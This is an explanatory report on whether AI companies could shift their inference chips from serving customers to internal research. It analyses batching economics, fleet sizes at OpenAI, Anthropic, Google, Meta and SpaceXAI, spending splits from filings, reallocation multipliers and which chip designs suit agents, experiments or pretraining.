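# Redirecting AI companies' inference fleets from customers to internal AI research

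## What does it mean to redirect an inference fleet?

Redirecting an inference fleet means switching the chips that run an AI company's models for customers to the company's own research. Inference is running a trained model to produce output, and the fleet is all the chips, owned or rented, that a company uses to do this for its customers. A chip that answers a customer's question about a spreadsheet can, a minute later, run a research agent, which is a copy of the model that writes code, starts an experiment and reads the results with little human direction. The switch requires no rewiring, and the same model can stay in the chip's memory, because only the source of the requests changes.

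Some companies redirect servers on a small scale every day. The Chinese developer DeepSeek wrote in its *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (2025) that it uses all its servers to answer users during the day and shifts some to research and training at night, when traffic is low. Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, said in a May 2026 interview, transcribed as Sozai's *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*, that Anthropic uses the same three families of chips to develop models, run them for its own staff and serve customers, and can change the split fairly quickly. The redirection that worries or tempts people is much bigger. It would take most of the fleet, perhaps for months, and customers would have to go without.

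### Training, inference and batching

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights. During training, the developer gives the model text or tasks, measures how far its output falls short, adjusts the weights slightly, and repeats this an enormous number of times. During inference, the weights don't change. The model takes in and produces text as tokens, each a word or part of a word.

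In *Spot Markets for AI Inference* (2026), Quanyan Zhu, an engineer at New York University, explains how a company serves requests. The company first loads a copy of the weights, called a replica, onto one or more chips; a large model may need eight or more. The replica then handles each request in two phases. In the first, prefill, it reads the prompt and builds a cache that summarises it. In the second, decode, it generates the answer one token at a time, and each token requires a pass through the whole model.

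Decoding makes poor use of a chip's arithmetic capacity. For each new token, the chip has to read the model's weights from memory, and at the batch sizes typical of interactive service, this takes longer than the calculation. But once the chip has read the weights, it can use them to generate tokens for many users in little more time than for one. So serving software groups requests into a batch and generates one token for each request per pass through the model.

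A bigger batch raises a replica's total output but slows the response to each user. To illustrate this real pattern with invented numbers, suppose that reading the weights takes 20 milliseconds and each request in the batch adds 0.2 milliseconds. With 10 requests in the batch, a pass takes 22 milliseconds, so each user gets about 45 tokens per second and the replica produces about 450 in total. With 100 requests, a pass takes 40 milliseconds, so each user gets 25 tokens per second and the replica produces 2,500 in total.

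Zhu expresses this as an exchange rate, dividing a replica's full output at the large batch size by its full output at the small one. The result is the number of tokens of slower work the company gives up for each token it delivers at a promised speed, which is 5.5 in the invented example. A fleet can therefore produce more tokens when chips move from serving users who are waiting for a response to research work that can run slowly. It is less clear how much of that gain a company would get, because memory for the caches limits the batch size and a company in a hurry may want its research agents to run fast as well. *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) models the same trade-off between the cost of a token and the speed of a single request.

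### Peak and slack

People use AI models mostly during their working day. Companies keep enough replicas running for the busiest hour because they cannot load weights quickly enough to meet a sudden surge. Zhu reports that one public marketplace for model access handles 2.6 times as many tokens in the busiest hour of the day as in the quietest. A fleet just large enough for that peak would be 69% busy on average, or 63% with a 10% safety margin. The remaining capacity is slack that the company has paid for but cannot save for later.

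These percentages come from a single marketplace, and a company with users on every continent probably has less slack. *SkyWalker* (2025) found that chatbot traffic in each of six countries had its own daily peak, while the total stayed fairly steady. Sizing the fleet for the worldwide peak cost 40.5% less than sizing each region for its own peak. Slack also occurs on a much shorter timescale. *Valve* (2026) describes production chips that switch between idle and fully busy as requests arrive in bursts, because the operator reserves capacity to respond as quickly as it has promised.

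Companies already try to fill the quiet hours. The major providers charge half price for requests that can wait up to a day. Anthropic has made peak-hour use count for more of a subscriber's allowance. Alderson (2026), in *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab*, interprets this as an attempt to shift demand to hours with spare capacity. Anthropic also schedules training around peak hours, according to a source quoted in Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026).

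A company gives up little by using slack for research, and it can do so without customers noticing. But by Zhu's figures, slack is at most about a third of a serving fleet, and discounted work already uses some of it. Using more than the slack reduces the service customers are paying for.

### Four uses for a redirected chip

A company that redirected its fleet could run automated researchers, let a model reason for a very long time about one problem, run more experiments, or add the chips to a large training run. The first two uses are inference, which the chips were already doing. Experiments are a mix of training and inference, since some train small models and others only test existing ones.

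An automated researcher is an AI system that carries out research tasks with little or no human direction. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) divides the work of human researchers into two roles. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments and decide which ideas get computing time, while research engineers write the code, monitor the runs and fix what breaks. AI systems already do a good deal of the engineering. A thousand agents doing such work put much the same load on the chips as a thousand customers using a coding assistant, so running automated researchers is the easiest of the four uses to switch to.

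Very long reasoning is also inference, but extra chips do little to speed up a single chain of reasoning. Each token depends on the one before it, so generating *n* tokens takes *n* sequential steps however much parallel hardware is available (*Self-Orchestrating Language Models*, 2026). At 100 tokens per second, a chain of a billion tokens would take about 116 days, and a company with a million idle chips would wait almost as long as one with a few dozen. A company could speed up the chain somewhat by using smaller batches, but it would mostly use the extra chips to run many attempts in parallel and keep the best.

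Making many attempts at a task helps when someone can tell which attempt is best. The philosopher Toby Ord argued in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Forethought, 2025) that extra inference helps most on tasks with checkable answers, such as some kinds of mathematics and programming. He also noted that many techniques at the time stopped improving results beyond a certain point, although OpenAI's o3 could already use 10,000 times as much compute as the company's smallest reasoning model.

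Running more experiments would ease a different shortage, that of experiment compute, which is the capacity researchers, human or automated, use to test most of their ideas by training or evaluating models. OpenAI says compute is one of the factors limiting its research, and expects it may matter more as other bottlenecks shrink. The number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026. OpenAI links the rise to heavier use of its coding agent but adds that its compute supply had also grown, so the record is weak evidence about either cause. The need for experiments also limits what a fleet full of automated researchers could do, because they would soon run short of useful work if no chips were left to test their ideas.

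The hardest switch is moving inference chips to a large training run. The chips in such a run work together on one model and constantly exchange results, so training benefits greatly from having them all in one data centre, whereas a company can spread inference over many sites. The type of chip also matters. Tom's Hardware reported that the mixture of chips in Colossus 1, a data centre belonging to Elon Musk's xAI, made it unsuitable for training the company's Grok models, and that Anthropic took it over for inference.

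The line between training and inference is blurry, mainly because of reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, the model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make the successful ones more likely. Producing the attempts is inference. Rao called the whole procedure "basically inference within a sandbox with a reward function". *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) reports that generating attempts took 49% of the time over 60 training steps of Qwen3-32B, a mid-sized open model, and 58% when the model reasoned at greater length. These figures come from one model in a set-up where each phase waits for the one before, so the shares at a large company may well differ. Still, serving chips could do a large part of reinforcement learning even if they were useless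 for updating the weights.

### What counts as research compute

R&D compute is the capacity a company spends on experiments, training runs, data generation and its own use of models for research. Serving compute is what it spends on customers' requests. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that AI companies publish how they divide their chips, using categories that show which uses are hard to classify. They count coding agents for staff, tests of new models and the practice attempts in reinforcement learning as internal inference, meaning inference for the company's own purposes. Most of this belongs to R&D compute, even though the chips do much the same work as when they serve customers. Dean and Larsen also separate out the customer traffic that a company later trains on, which it would lose if it stopped serving customers.

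How dramatic a redirection sounds depends heavily on which category of compute is measured. A company with 100 chips might use 50 to serve customers, 10 to run research agents and 40 for other research. If it moves all 50 serving chips to research agents, the capacity for agents rises sixfold, from 10 to 60, but total R&D compute only doubles, from 50 to 100. Each of these ratios is a reallocation multiplier, the capacity for some internal use after the shift divided by the capacity for that use before it. A multiplier means little unless the use is specified.

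### Hardware that already exists

Companies use many kinds of chip, so their fleets are usually compared in H100-equivalents, or H100e, named after a widely used Nvidia chip. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) calculates a chip's H100e by dividing the number of 8-bit operations it can perform per second, at its rated peak, by the H100's. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as 2.3 million H100e. The unit is convenient but crude for inference, because it measures arithmetic, while decoding depends more on how fast a chip can read its memory. Two fleets with the same H100e rating could therefore generate quite different numbers of tokens.

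OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). That total covers research, training and inference, so only part of it was available to redirect. It probably excludes the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers, and OpenAI does not control those chips.

The hardware in an inference fleet is already installed and switched on. Loading a different model onto a chip takes seconds for a small model and minutes for a large one. New capacity takes much longer. Rao said that nobody can buy a gigawatt of compute and have it delivered the next week, and a deal for Google's chips that Anthropic signed in April 2026 begins only in 2027. Installation adds a further delay after delivery. The cloud company CoreWeave said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, though it had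 cut this to weeks by the end of that year.

This difference in speed is why people who worry about sudden AI progress pay attention to serving fleets. Toner and colleagues report on a July 2025 workshop where researchers, forecasters and policy experts discussed the automation of AI research. The participants disagreed widely about how likely a runaway acceleration is, but broadly agreed that it is possible and calls for preparation now. One possibility they raised is that research speeds up enormously inside a company, in secret, and outsiders see little until the resulting systems are deployed in the world. They also listed compute among the things that might limit such an acceleration. If compute does limit it, the serving fleet is the most readily available source of more, and a company could use it long before new data centres opened.

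Ord also notes that once training ends, the chips that trained a model are free to run copies of it, perhaps millions by an estimate he cites from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The number of copies affects how much impact the model has on the day it is ready. A serving fleet would add to that number, and a model good enough to do research by itself could start with all of those copies. But a model that has to reason at length to reach that standard can take on fewer tasks at once. By Ord's arithmetic, a model that needs 100 times as much inference for each task can take on only a hundredth as many, and the first automated researchers may well be models of that kind.

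## How much of the labs' compute serves customers?

The number of chips a redirection could free depends on the size of a company's fleet and the share of it that serves customers. At Anthropic, serving customers took somewhere between a quarter and a third of spending on compute in the first half of 2026. Discussions of redirection often assume that serving takes at least as much compute as research, which was about right for OpenAI in 2025 but wrong for Anthropic in that period. There is much less evidence on Google, Meta and SpaceX.

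### OpenAI's split

OpenAI spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), which relies on press reports for both figures. About $5 billion of the 2024 total went to R&D, according to Denain and Wu's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (2026). That leaves about $1.8 billion, or 26%, presumably almost all for serving customers. For 2025, Epoch AI puts R&D compute at about $8 billion, half of the total. So spending on serving customers more than quadrupled in a year, and its share of the total nearly doubled.

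OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. Epoch AI gives no split for that sum, and after such a large change between 2024 and 2025, the even split may no longer hold.

### Anthropic's filing

The best evidence for 2026 comes from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed in October to sell shares to the public. News reports of the costs in it seem to conflict. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) gives $2.4 billion as the cost of serving customers in the first six months of the year and $9.7 billion as the cost of computing and infrastructure for research and development, a total of $12.1 billion. But *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives $8.945 billion as Anthropic's entire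 compute and infrastructure expense for those six months.

The smaller six-month total, $8.945 billion, is almost certainly right. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, gives $5.6 billion for the second quarter, which leaves about $3.3 billion for the first. If the total had been $12.1 billion, Anthropic would have spent $6.5 billion in the first quarter and then cut back while its revenue more than doubled. An amended version of the filing also supports the smaller total. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile by an investment research firm, lists $18.808 billion for the first nine months and $9.863 billion for the third quarter, which leaves exactly $8.945 billion for the first six months.

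The $9.7 billion is probably Anthropic's whole research and development (R&D) budget, including salaries. That would fit the rest of the accounts. Revenue of $16.3 billion and an operating loss of $0.7 billion imply operating costs of about $17 billion. After $2.4 billion for serving customers and $9.7 billion for R&D, about $4.9 billion would remain for selling the product and running the company.

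If so, serving took about 27% of Anthropic's compute spending and R&D took most of the other $6.5 billion. In *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, Downing (2026) similarly estimates that less than a third went to serving customers. The true share is below 27% if the $2.4 billion includes costs other than chips, such as customer support. It is above 27% if Anthropic books the cost of serving free users elsewhere, such as under marketing.

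The share of Anthropic's compute spending that goes to serving customers also seems to have fallen. Kahn reports that the cost of serving customers rose 135% from a year earlier, which implies it was about $1.0 billion in the first half of 2025, or about 44% of that half's total compute expense of $2.334 billion. Anthropic's revenue grew fourteenfold over the following year, but its research compute grew faster than its serving compute, so rapid revenue growth does not necessarily raise the share of compute used to serve customers.

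The share may have changed again since June. Anthropic attributed its lower third-quarter margin mainly to buying about $5 billion of expensive short-term compute. Sacra does not split that quarter's expense between customers and research.

### How large the fleets are

Epoch AI estimates the fleets of five American developers. The totals below are in H100e and cover research, training and serving together.

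| Developer | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | 90% interval for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 384,000 | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248,000 | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 203,000 | 0.64 million | 0.59–0.79 million |

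Epoch AI calculates the intervals by drawing many random sets of plausible inputs, estimating the fleet for each set and reporting the range that holds the middle 90% of the results. Its central figures differ slightly between versions. For example, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives 615,000 for SpaceXAI.

The OpenAI estimate starts from the company's disclosure that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI thinks this most likely means the peak draw of the computing equipment alone, but allows a 10% chance that it also covers cooling and other overheads, in which case there would be fewer chips. To work out which chips the power runs, Epoch AI assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year match the mix Nvidia was selling about three months earlier, since OpenAI mostly rents Nvidia chips on multi-year contracts. The mix matters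 because newer chips do more with the same power. An H100 needs about 1,450 watts, including its share of the server and other equipment. A GB200, from Nvidia's next generation, needs about 2,090 watts but counts as 2.53 H100e.

Cloud spending provides a check on the estimates from power. Epoch AI takes a company's annualized spending at the end of the year and divides it by the price of an H100e-hour and the 8,760 hours in a year. For OpenAI at the end of 2025, this gives 1.64 million H100e, close to the result from power. The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, when spending gives 506,000 and power gives 384,000. Anthropic's 2024 figure is based mainly on spending. At $1.95 an hour, $3.58 billion a year pays for about 209,000 H100e.

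Anthropic's 2025 figure is less reliable than OpenAI's because the power estimate behind it, 1.4 gigawatts, comes from a memo that OpenAI wrote for its investors. OpenAI is a competitor and may well have got the number wrong or skewed it. Some physical evidence suggests that it is not wildly off. Epoch AI estimates that one Amazon campus in Indiana, built for Anthropic, had Trainium2 chips equivalent to about 470,000 H100s at the end of 2025, and Anthropic rented many other chips elsewhere.

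If half of OpenAI's fleet served customers at the end of 2025, that was about 870,000 H100e. For Anthropic, a serving share of 27% to 44% would mean roughly 320,000 to 520,000. Both fleets have grown a great deal since. Some forecasters expect each company to have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026. Epoch AI takes this to suggest about four times as many H100e as a year earlier, which would put OpenAI near 7 million. Anthropic would have 4.3 to 5.2 million even if chips had not improved since 2025. Its serving fleet could therefore more than double, to over a million H100e, even if the serving share fell from 44% to 27%.

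### Google, Meta and SpaceX

Google DeepMind's total compute is partly a guess, and its split between customers and internal work is even less certain. Epoch AI estimates that Google had the equivalent of about 3.4 million H100 chips in operation at the end of 2025. Google's finance chief says about half of the company's machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which rents chips to outsiders and also runs Gemini, DeepMind's model, for business customers. Epoch AI guesses that Gemini uses about 35% of the cloud half, and that DeepMind's research and consumer products use about 57% of the other half.

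In that central case, Gemini's business customers alone use about 600,000 H100e, or 38% of DeepMind's total. Consumer use adds to that, so research would get less than 62%. But the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepMind's training takes about 40% of all Google's compute, which would be nearly 1.4 million H100e and leave little for customers. Epoch AI points out that this is hard to reconcile with half of the compute going to the cloud business. DeepMind's serving share could plausibly be anything from an eighth to more than half, and any figure in between is too uncertain to rely on heavily.

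Epoch AI has no estimate of how Meta's compute splits between research and serving. The difficulty is separating the AI lab's chips from those that run the systems choosing which posts and advertisements people see on Meta's social networks. Epoch AI gives the lab about half of Meta's working chips, with a range from a third to four-fifths. The rest, about 800,000 H100e in the central case, run inference for those other systems. Meta could in principle give these chips to its lab as well, but that would hurt the advertising business that funds the rest of the company.

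SpaceX's accounts give weak evidence of how SpaceXAI divides its compute. In 2025 the AI division's infrastructure and cloud costs rose by $1.44 billion for R&D and by $412 million for serving users, so serving made up about 22% of the increase. These figures exclude chip depreciation, and the division includes the social network X. SpaceX also rents spare capacity to competitors. By Epoch AI's estimate, its two main data centres held about 1.4 million H100e in mid-2026, of which about 1.1 million remained for SpaceXAI after Anthropic's share. Google was due to rent about 280,000 more from October.

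### Why shares of spending are not shares of chips

The splits for OpenAI and Anthropic measure spending, but a redirection moves chips, and the two can be far from proportional. Anthropic spent 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025 but ended the year with 68% as many H100e, by Epoch AI's central estimates. This may be partly because Amazon's and Google's own chips cost less to rent than Nvidia's, and partly because Anthropic added much of its capacity late in the year.

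Differences in chip prices can also make spending a misleading measure of compute within one company. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company spends equal amounts on research and serving, but pays $2.00 per H100e-hour for its research chips and $1.33 for its serving chips. Serving then has 60% of the capacity, and moving all of it to research would multiply research compute by 2.5, not by 2 as an estimate based on spending would give. If the research chips cost less than the serving chips, that estimate would be too high. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published enough to show which case applies to it.

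Even if OpenAI split its 2025 spending evenly between research and customers, the split in December could have been quite different, because its fleet more than quadrupled during the year. Google doesn't pay a cloud company's profit margin on its own chips, and Epoch AI thinks it may pay less than $1 per H100e-hour. A dollar of research spending therefore buys much more capacity at Google than at OpenAI.

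The same number of chips can also do different amounts of work. Denain and Wu note that research uses chips less efficiently than a final training run, because experiments fail, wait for one another or need debugging. A serving chip that moves to research may sit idle more than one would infer from the H100e figure.

### Inference inside R&D

Some of the confusion about the premise comes from counting internal inference as service to customers, when most of it belongs to R&D. Denain and Wu found that the final training runs of released models took only about 10% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024. The shares at two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, were 23% and 12%. The rest went to experiments, unreleased models and synthetic data, which is training material that a model writes through internal inference.

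Nobody outside the companies knows how much R&D compute is inference, but including it could greatly increase inference's share of total compute. If half of Anthropic's R&D compute in early 2026 was inference, then inference took about 63% of all its compute, while serving customers took only 27%. The rest of that inference was already supporting research, so anyone who assumed the whole 63% could be redirected would wrongly conclude that redirection could triple research compute.

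### The reallocation multiplier

Let *s* be the share of a company's compute that serves customers and *r* the share that goes to R&D. If the company moves all its serving chips to research, R&D compute grows by a factor of (*r* + *s*)/*r*. This factor is 2 with an even split, but only 1.25 when *s* is 0.2 and *r* is 0.8.

Internal agents use a share *i* of compute, which is part of *r*. If every serving chip starts running agents, their compute grows by a factor of (*i* + *s*)/*i*, which is 5 when *i* is 0.05 and *s* is 0.2. The table applies both formulas to the spending shares, assuming that compute is split in the same proportions as spending and that everything outside serving is R&D. The agent shares of 5% and 15% are only illustrations.

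| Case | Serving share | R&D multiplier | Agent multiplier if agents hold 5% | Agent multiplier if agents hold 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 26% | 1.4 | 6.3 | 2.8 |
| OpenAI, 2025 | 50% | 2.0 | 11 | 4.3 |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | 44% | 1.8 | 9.8 | 3.9 |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | 27% | 1.4 | 6.4 | 2.8 |

These are upper limits, since they assume that customers get no service. If a company moves only a fraction *f* of its serving chips, the R&D multiplier is 1 + *fs*/*r*. Moving a third of the fleet, about the most that slack could provide, would multiply R&D compute by 1.33 for OpenAI on its 2025 split and by 1.12 for Anthropic on its 2026 split.

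Third-party hosting, where a cloud company sells access to a developer's model from its own data centres, lowers Anthropic's figure further. Anthropic pays for the chips that Amazon, Google and Microsoft use to offer its models, so they count towards its 27%, but it may not be able to redirect them. Epoch AI estimates that this business brought in 20% to 25% of Anthropic's inference revenue in 2025. If it also uses a quarter of the serving chips, the R&D multiplier falls from about 1.4 to 1.3. OpenAI's figures probably leave out the equivalent chips at Microsoft, so its multiplier needs no such correction. Epoch AI estimates that those chips amount to up to about a quarter the size of OpenAI's own fleet.

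An R&D multiplier of 1.4 is also small next to the normal growth of these fleets. A company whose compute grows fourfold in a year gains that much in about three months, and doubles its compute in six, without turning away customers. Redirection would bring the gain immediately and on top of that growth, which could matter a lot in a race, but the company would soon have had that much compute anyway.

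The agent multipliers look much larger, but they depend almost entirely on *i*, which companies don't publish. They also shrink as companies use more agents in their ordinary work. A company could get the same increase without taking chips from customers. With *s* at 0.2, *r* at 0.8 and *i* at 0.05, it could have five times as many agents if it moved a little over a quarter of its other research chips to them. It would lose experiments and training instead of revenue, which some companies might prefer.

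## Can chips that serve customers do research instead?

The reallocation multipliers above assume that a chip is as useful to researchers as it was to customers. This is nearly true for research agents, because they put the same kind of load on a chip as customers do. Most serving chips can also run small experiments and produce practice attempts for reinforcement learning. They are least useful for a large pretraining run, the long first stage of training in which a model learns from a huge amount of text.

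### Memory and arithmetic

A chip's memory bandwidth is how fast it can move numbers from its main memory to its arithmetic units. Google announced a pair of chips in April 2026, and the TPU 8i is the one for inference. It can read 8,601 gigabytes per second from its main memory and perform 10.1 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second, according to *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026).

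Suppose a model has 400 billion weights, each stored in 4 bits (half a byte). The model takes up 200 gigabytes, which fits in the TPU 8i's 288 gigabytes of memory. To generate one token, the chip reads all 200 gigabytes, which takes 23 milliseconds. It also performs about two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition, which together take only 0.08 milliseconds. With a single user, the arithmetic units would sit idle more than 99% of the time.

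Batching requests uses more of the chip's arithmetic capacity. With about 290 requests in the batch, the arithmetic would take as long as reading the weights. But only 88 gigabytes of memory are free for the requests' caches. If each cache takes up 2 gigabytes, as it might for an agent with a long history, only 44 requests fit. The chip has to read these caches as well as the weights, so a pass takes 33 milliseconds. The arithmetic takes only 3.5 milliseconds, so even with its memory full, the chip uses about a tenth of its arithmetic capacity.

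Many large models use a mixture-of-experts design, where each token passes through only a small share of the weights. This reduces arithmetic more than it reduces the reading of weights from memory, because different tokens in a batch use different weights, so memory bandwidth matters even more.

Training the same model is a different kind of load, limited mainly by arithmetic speed. It takes about six operations per weight for each token of text, two to run the model and four to work out how to adjust it. It also needs more memory, commonly 16 bytes per weight, because the developer keeps a high-precision copy of the weights and a record of recent adjustments. The total is 6.4 terabytes, or 200 gigabytes on each of 32 chips. Each chip can again read its share in 23 milliseconds, but if a training step covers a million tokens, each chip has 7.4 seconds of arithmetic to do, even at its full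 4-bit speed, so doubling the memory bandwidth would hardly shorten the step.

Chip designers can therefore favour one job or the other. The table compares the TPU 8i with its training counterpart, the TPU 8t, and with Nvidia's Vera Rubin R200, whose figures come from Tom's Hardware. The last column gives the ratio of arithmetic speed to bandwidth, which should be low for generating tokens and high for training.

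| Chip | Peak 4-bit operations per second | Main memory | Memory bandwidth | Operations per byte read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPU 8t | 12.6 quadrillion | 216 GB | 6.5 TB/s | 1,930 |
| Nvidia R200 | 35 quadrillion | 288 GB | 22 TB/s | 1,590 |
| TPU 8i | 10.1 quadrillion | 288 GB | 8.6 TB/s | 1,170 |

Memory capacity can have a large effect on output. A pair of TPU 8i inference chips sharing the 400-billion-weight model has room for 188 requests with 2-gigabyte caches, while a pair of TPU 8t chips has room for 116. A pass takes about 33 milliseconds on either pair, so the 8i pair generates about 60% more tokens, although its rated arithmetic speed is 20% lower. Ranking the chips by H100e would wrongly put the 8t ahead for this job.

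### What each use needs

Automated researchers, like customers' coding assistants, need a lot of memory and high bandwidth. They need fast arithmetic mainly during prefill, when they read papers, code and the output of their own programs. They need fast links only among the few chips that hold one copy of the model. Nearly all of a serving fleet therefore suits them.

Agents also need ordinary processors to run the code they write, which a serving fleet may lack. A customer's coding assistant often runs its code on the customer's own computer, but a company that replaces the customer with a research agent has to supply that computer itself. The isolated environments in which agents run code, called sandboxes, can be started quickly. Google's cloud service can start 300 a second, according to a summary on daily.dev, so 100,000 would take under six minutes. Supplying enough processors and ordinary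 memory to run them could be harder.

Very long reasoning needs the same things as agents, but memory size matters more because the cache grows with the chain of reasoning. Links between chips also matter if the company wants a single chain to run fast. In the example above, a single chain on one TPU 8i runs at about 43 tokens per second. Splitting the weights over eight chips would cut the time to read them to 2.9 milliseconds per token, which would allow up to 344 tokens per second before counting the time the chips spend exchanging results. The TPU 8i suits this well because a message between any two chips in a group of 1,024 needs at most seven hops, compared with 16 in the grid-like layout that Google uses for training.

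Serving chips can also produce the practice attempts for reinforcement learning. Google Cloud's product page *Tensor Processing Units* describes the TPU 8i as optimised for both inference and reinforcement learning. If research chips update the weights, the company has to send the new weights to the serving chips regularly. Sending 200 gigabytes over a 400-gigabit-per-second link takes four seconds, which is tolerable if the chips spend minutes on each round of attempts.

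Small experiments need fast arithmetic but few chips. Training a model with 7 billion weights takes 112 gigabytes by the 16-byte rule, plus some working space, so a single TPU 8i could hold it. Converge Digest reports that Amazon's Trainium chips come in servers of 64 that share 6 terabytes of memory. Each second-generation chip, or Trainium2, can perform about 1.3 quadrillion 8-bit operations per second, according to Epoch AI. At 40% of that speed, one server could train the 7-billion-weight model on 140 billion tokens in about two days.

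Experiments of that size would never need a link outside the server. The Indiana campus that Amazon built for Anthropic had about 700,000 Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, the equivalent of nearly 11,000 such servers. Not all of those chips served customers. Researchers also need runs that use hundreds or thousands of chips, because some ideas work in small models but fail in large ones.

A large pretraining run needs fast arithmetic, enough memory for the training state and, above all, links between chips, because the chips divide up each step and must combine their proposed adjustments to the model before starting the next. Google connects the TPU 8t in groups of 9,600 and can join more than 134,000 chips in one data-centre network. A TPU 8i group has at most 1,152 chips, of which up to 1,024 are active. Gupta and Mugazambi write that both chips support every stage of a model's life,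 so pretraining on the TPU 8i is possible. Compared with the TPU 8t, the run would lose a fifth of the arithmetic speed per chip and probably more to slower communication.

### Chips made mainly for inference

Chips specialised for inference made up little of OpenAI's and Anthropic's serving fleets at the end of 2025. By Epoch AI's estimate, OpenAI had about three of Nvidia's older Hopper chips for every two of its newer Blackwell chips. Companies use both generations for training as well as inference. About half of Anthropic's fleet, measured by power, was probably Trainium2, and most of the rest was Google's TPUs and Nvidia's chips. Anthropic also uses all of these chips for research.

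Trainium2 can train models as well as run them, but it has only about two-thirds of an H100's rated 8-bit speed. If each chip has an equal share of its server's memory, it has 96 gigabytes, so the 400-billion-weight model would need at least three chips to hold its weights. The model's training state, at 6.4 terabytes, would slightly exceed the memory of a 64-chip server, so the training run would have to use the slower network between servers.

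Google's split between training and inference chips is more likely to matter in future. According to ServeTheHome's *Google's TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), the company used to roughly alternate between designs that favoured inference and designs that favoured training, and this is the first time it has released both in one year. In November 2026, Google Cloud still listed every eighth-generation chip as "coming soon" and was selling the previous generation, Ironwood, for both large-scale training and inference. As the TPU 8i replaces Ironwood in serving fleets, those fleets will become better at running agents but worse at pretraining for their size.

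Google has also announced the TPU 8i Max, which has twice the arithmetic speed and bandwidth of the TPU 8i. Another new chip, the TPU 8tx, is for confidential inference, but Google also recommends it for small-scale training, so it could run experiments too.

Cerebras and Groq took a more extreme approach to inference by keeping the weights in memory on the chip itself, which is much faster than main memory but takes up far more silicon per byte. The TPU 8i has 384 megabytes of this memory, so holding the 200-gigabyte model in on-chip memory alone would take about 520 chips, and holding its training state would take nearly 17,000. Cerebras needs far fewer because it makes each chip from an entire silicon wafer. Chips like these could run one chain of reasoning very fast, but they would be an expensive way to run many agents with long histories or to train a large model.

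A chip built for reading prompts has the opposite weakness. During prefill, it processes many prompt tokens together, so the work is mostly arithmetic, as in training. Nvidia's Rubin CPX, announced in 2025 for this job, pairs fast arithmetic with cheaper, slower memory. In a research fleet, it could process long documents and large codebases for agents, but it would be slow at generating their answers. It looks better suited to small training experiments than to decoding, though it might well lack the software and chip-to-chip links for training.

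OpenAI has been developing its own chip with Broadcom. If it uses many of these chips for serving, what kinds of research its fleet can do will depend mainly on how much arithmetic each chip can do in higher-precision formats and how many chips the network connects, as with the TPU 8i.

### Low-precision numbers

Inference chips get much of their speed from calculating with very short numbers. A 4-bit number can take only 16 different values. That is often enough for running a finished model, because a developer can round the weights once and check that the answers are still good. Training repeatedly changes the weights by tiny amounts, and rounding to the nearest of 16 values would erase most of these changes.

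Training therefore mixes formats, using short numbers for most of the multiplication and longer ones where small differences matter. According to ServeTheHome, Google's engineers said at the Hot Chips conference that not all the operations suit 4 bits. If a run used 8-bit arithmetic throughout, at half the 4-bit speed, the 7.4-second training step would take nearly 15 seconds. A fleet could thus be half as useful for experiments as its 4-bit rating suggests, or less, and still run agents just as well.

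### Mixed chips and scattered sites

Colossus 1, the xAI data centre that Anthropic took over, is the usual example of a fleet that suits inference but not training. It had roughly 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 20,000 GB200s. Tom's Hardware reports that the investment bank Mirae Asset Securities blames this mix, because the faster chips have to wait for the slower ones at every step of a training run. The bank's report put the chips' effective speed at 11% of their rated speed, while Meta and Google typically get 40% or more.

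Waiting for slower chips cannot explain most of that gap. The H100 and H200 have the same rated arithmetic speed, and a GB200 counts as 2.53 H100e, so the site had about 251,000 H100e in total. If every chip ran at the pace of an H100, the site would still deliver 220,000 H100e, or 88% of that total. xAI could also have left the GB200s out. Network trouble, failures or immature software probably explain more of the gap than the mixture of chips does. IDC's *Anthropic, SpaceXAI, and the New Compute Race in AI* (2026) describes Anthropic's deal as covering both training and inference, which also suggests that the site has some use for training.

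Distance between sites is a harder problem. Suppose two distant sites, each with 3,200 TPU 8i chips, train the 400-billion-weight model together. A million-token step takes each site about 0.07 seconds. If the sites then exchange adjustments of 2 bytes per weight, they have to send 800 gigabytes. That takes 6.4 seconds over a link that carries a terabit per second, so the chips would be idle almost all the time.

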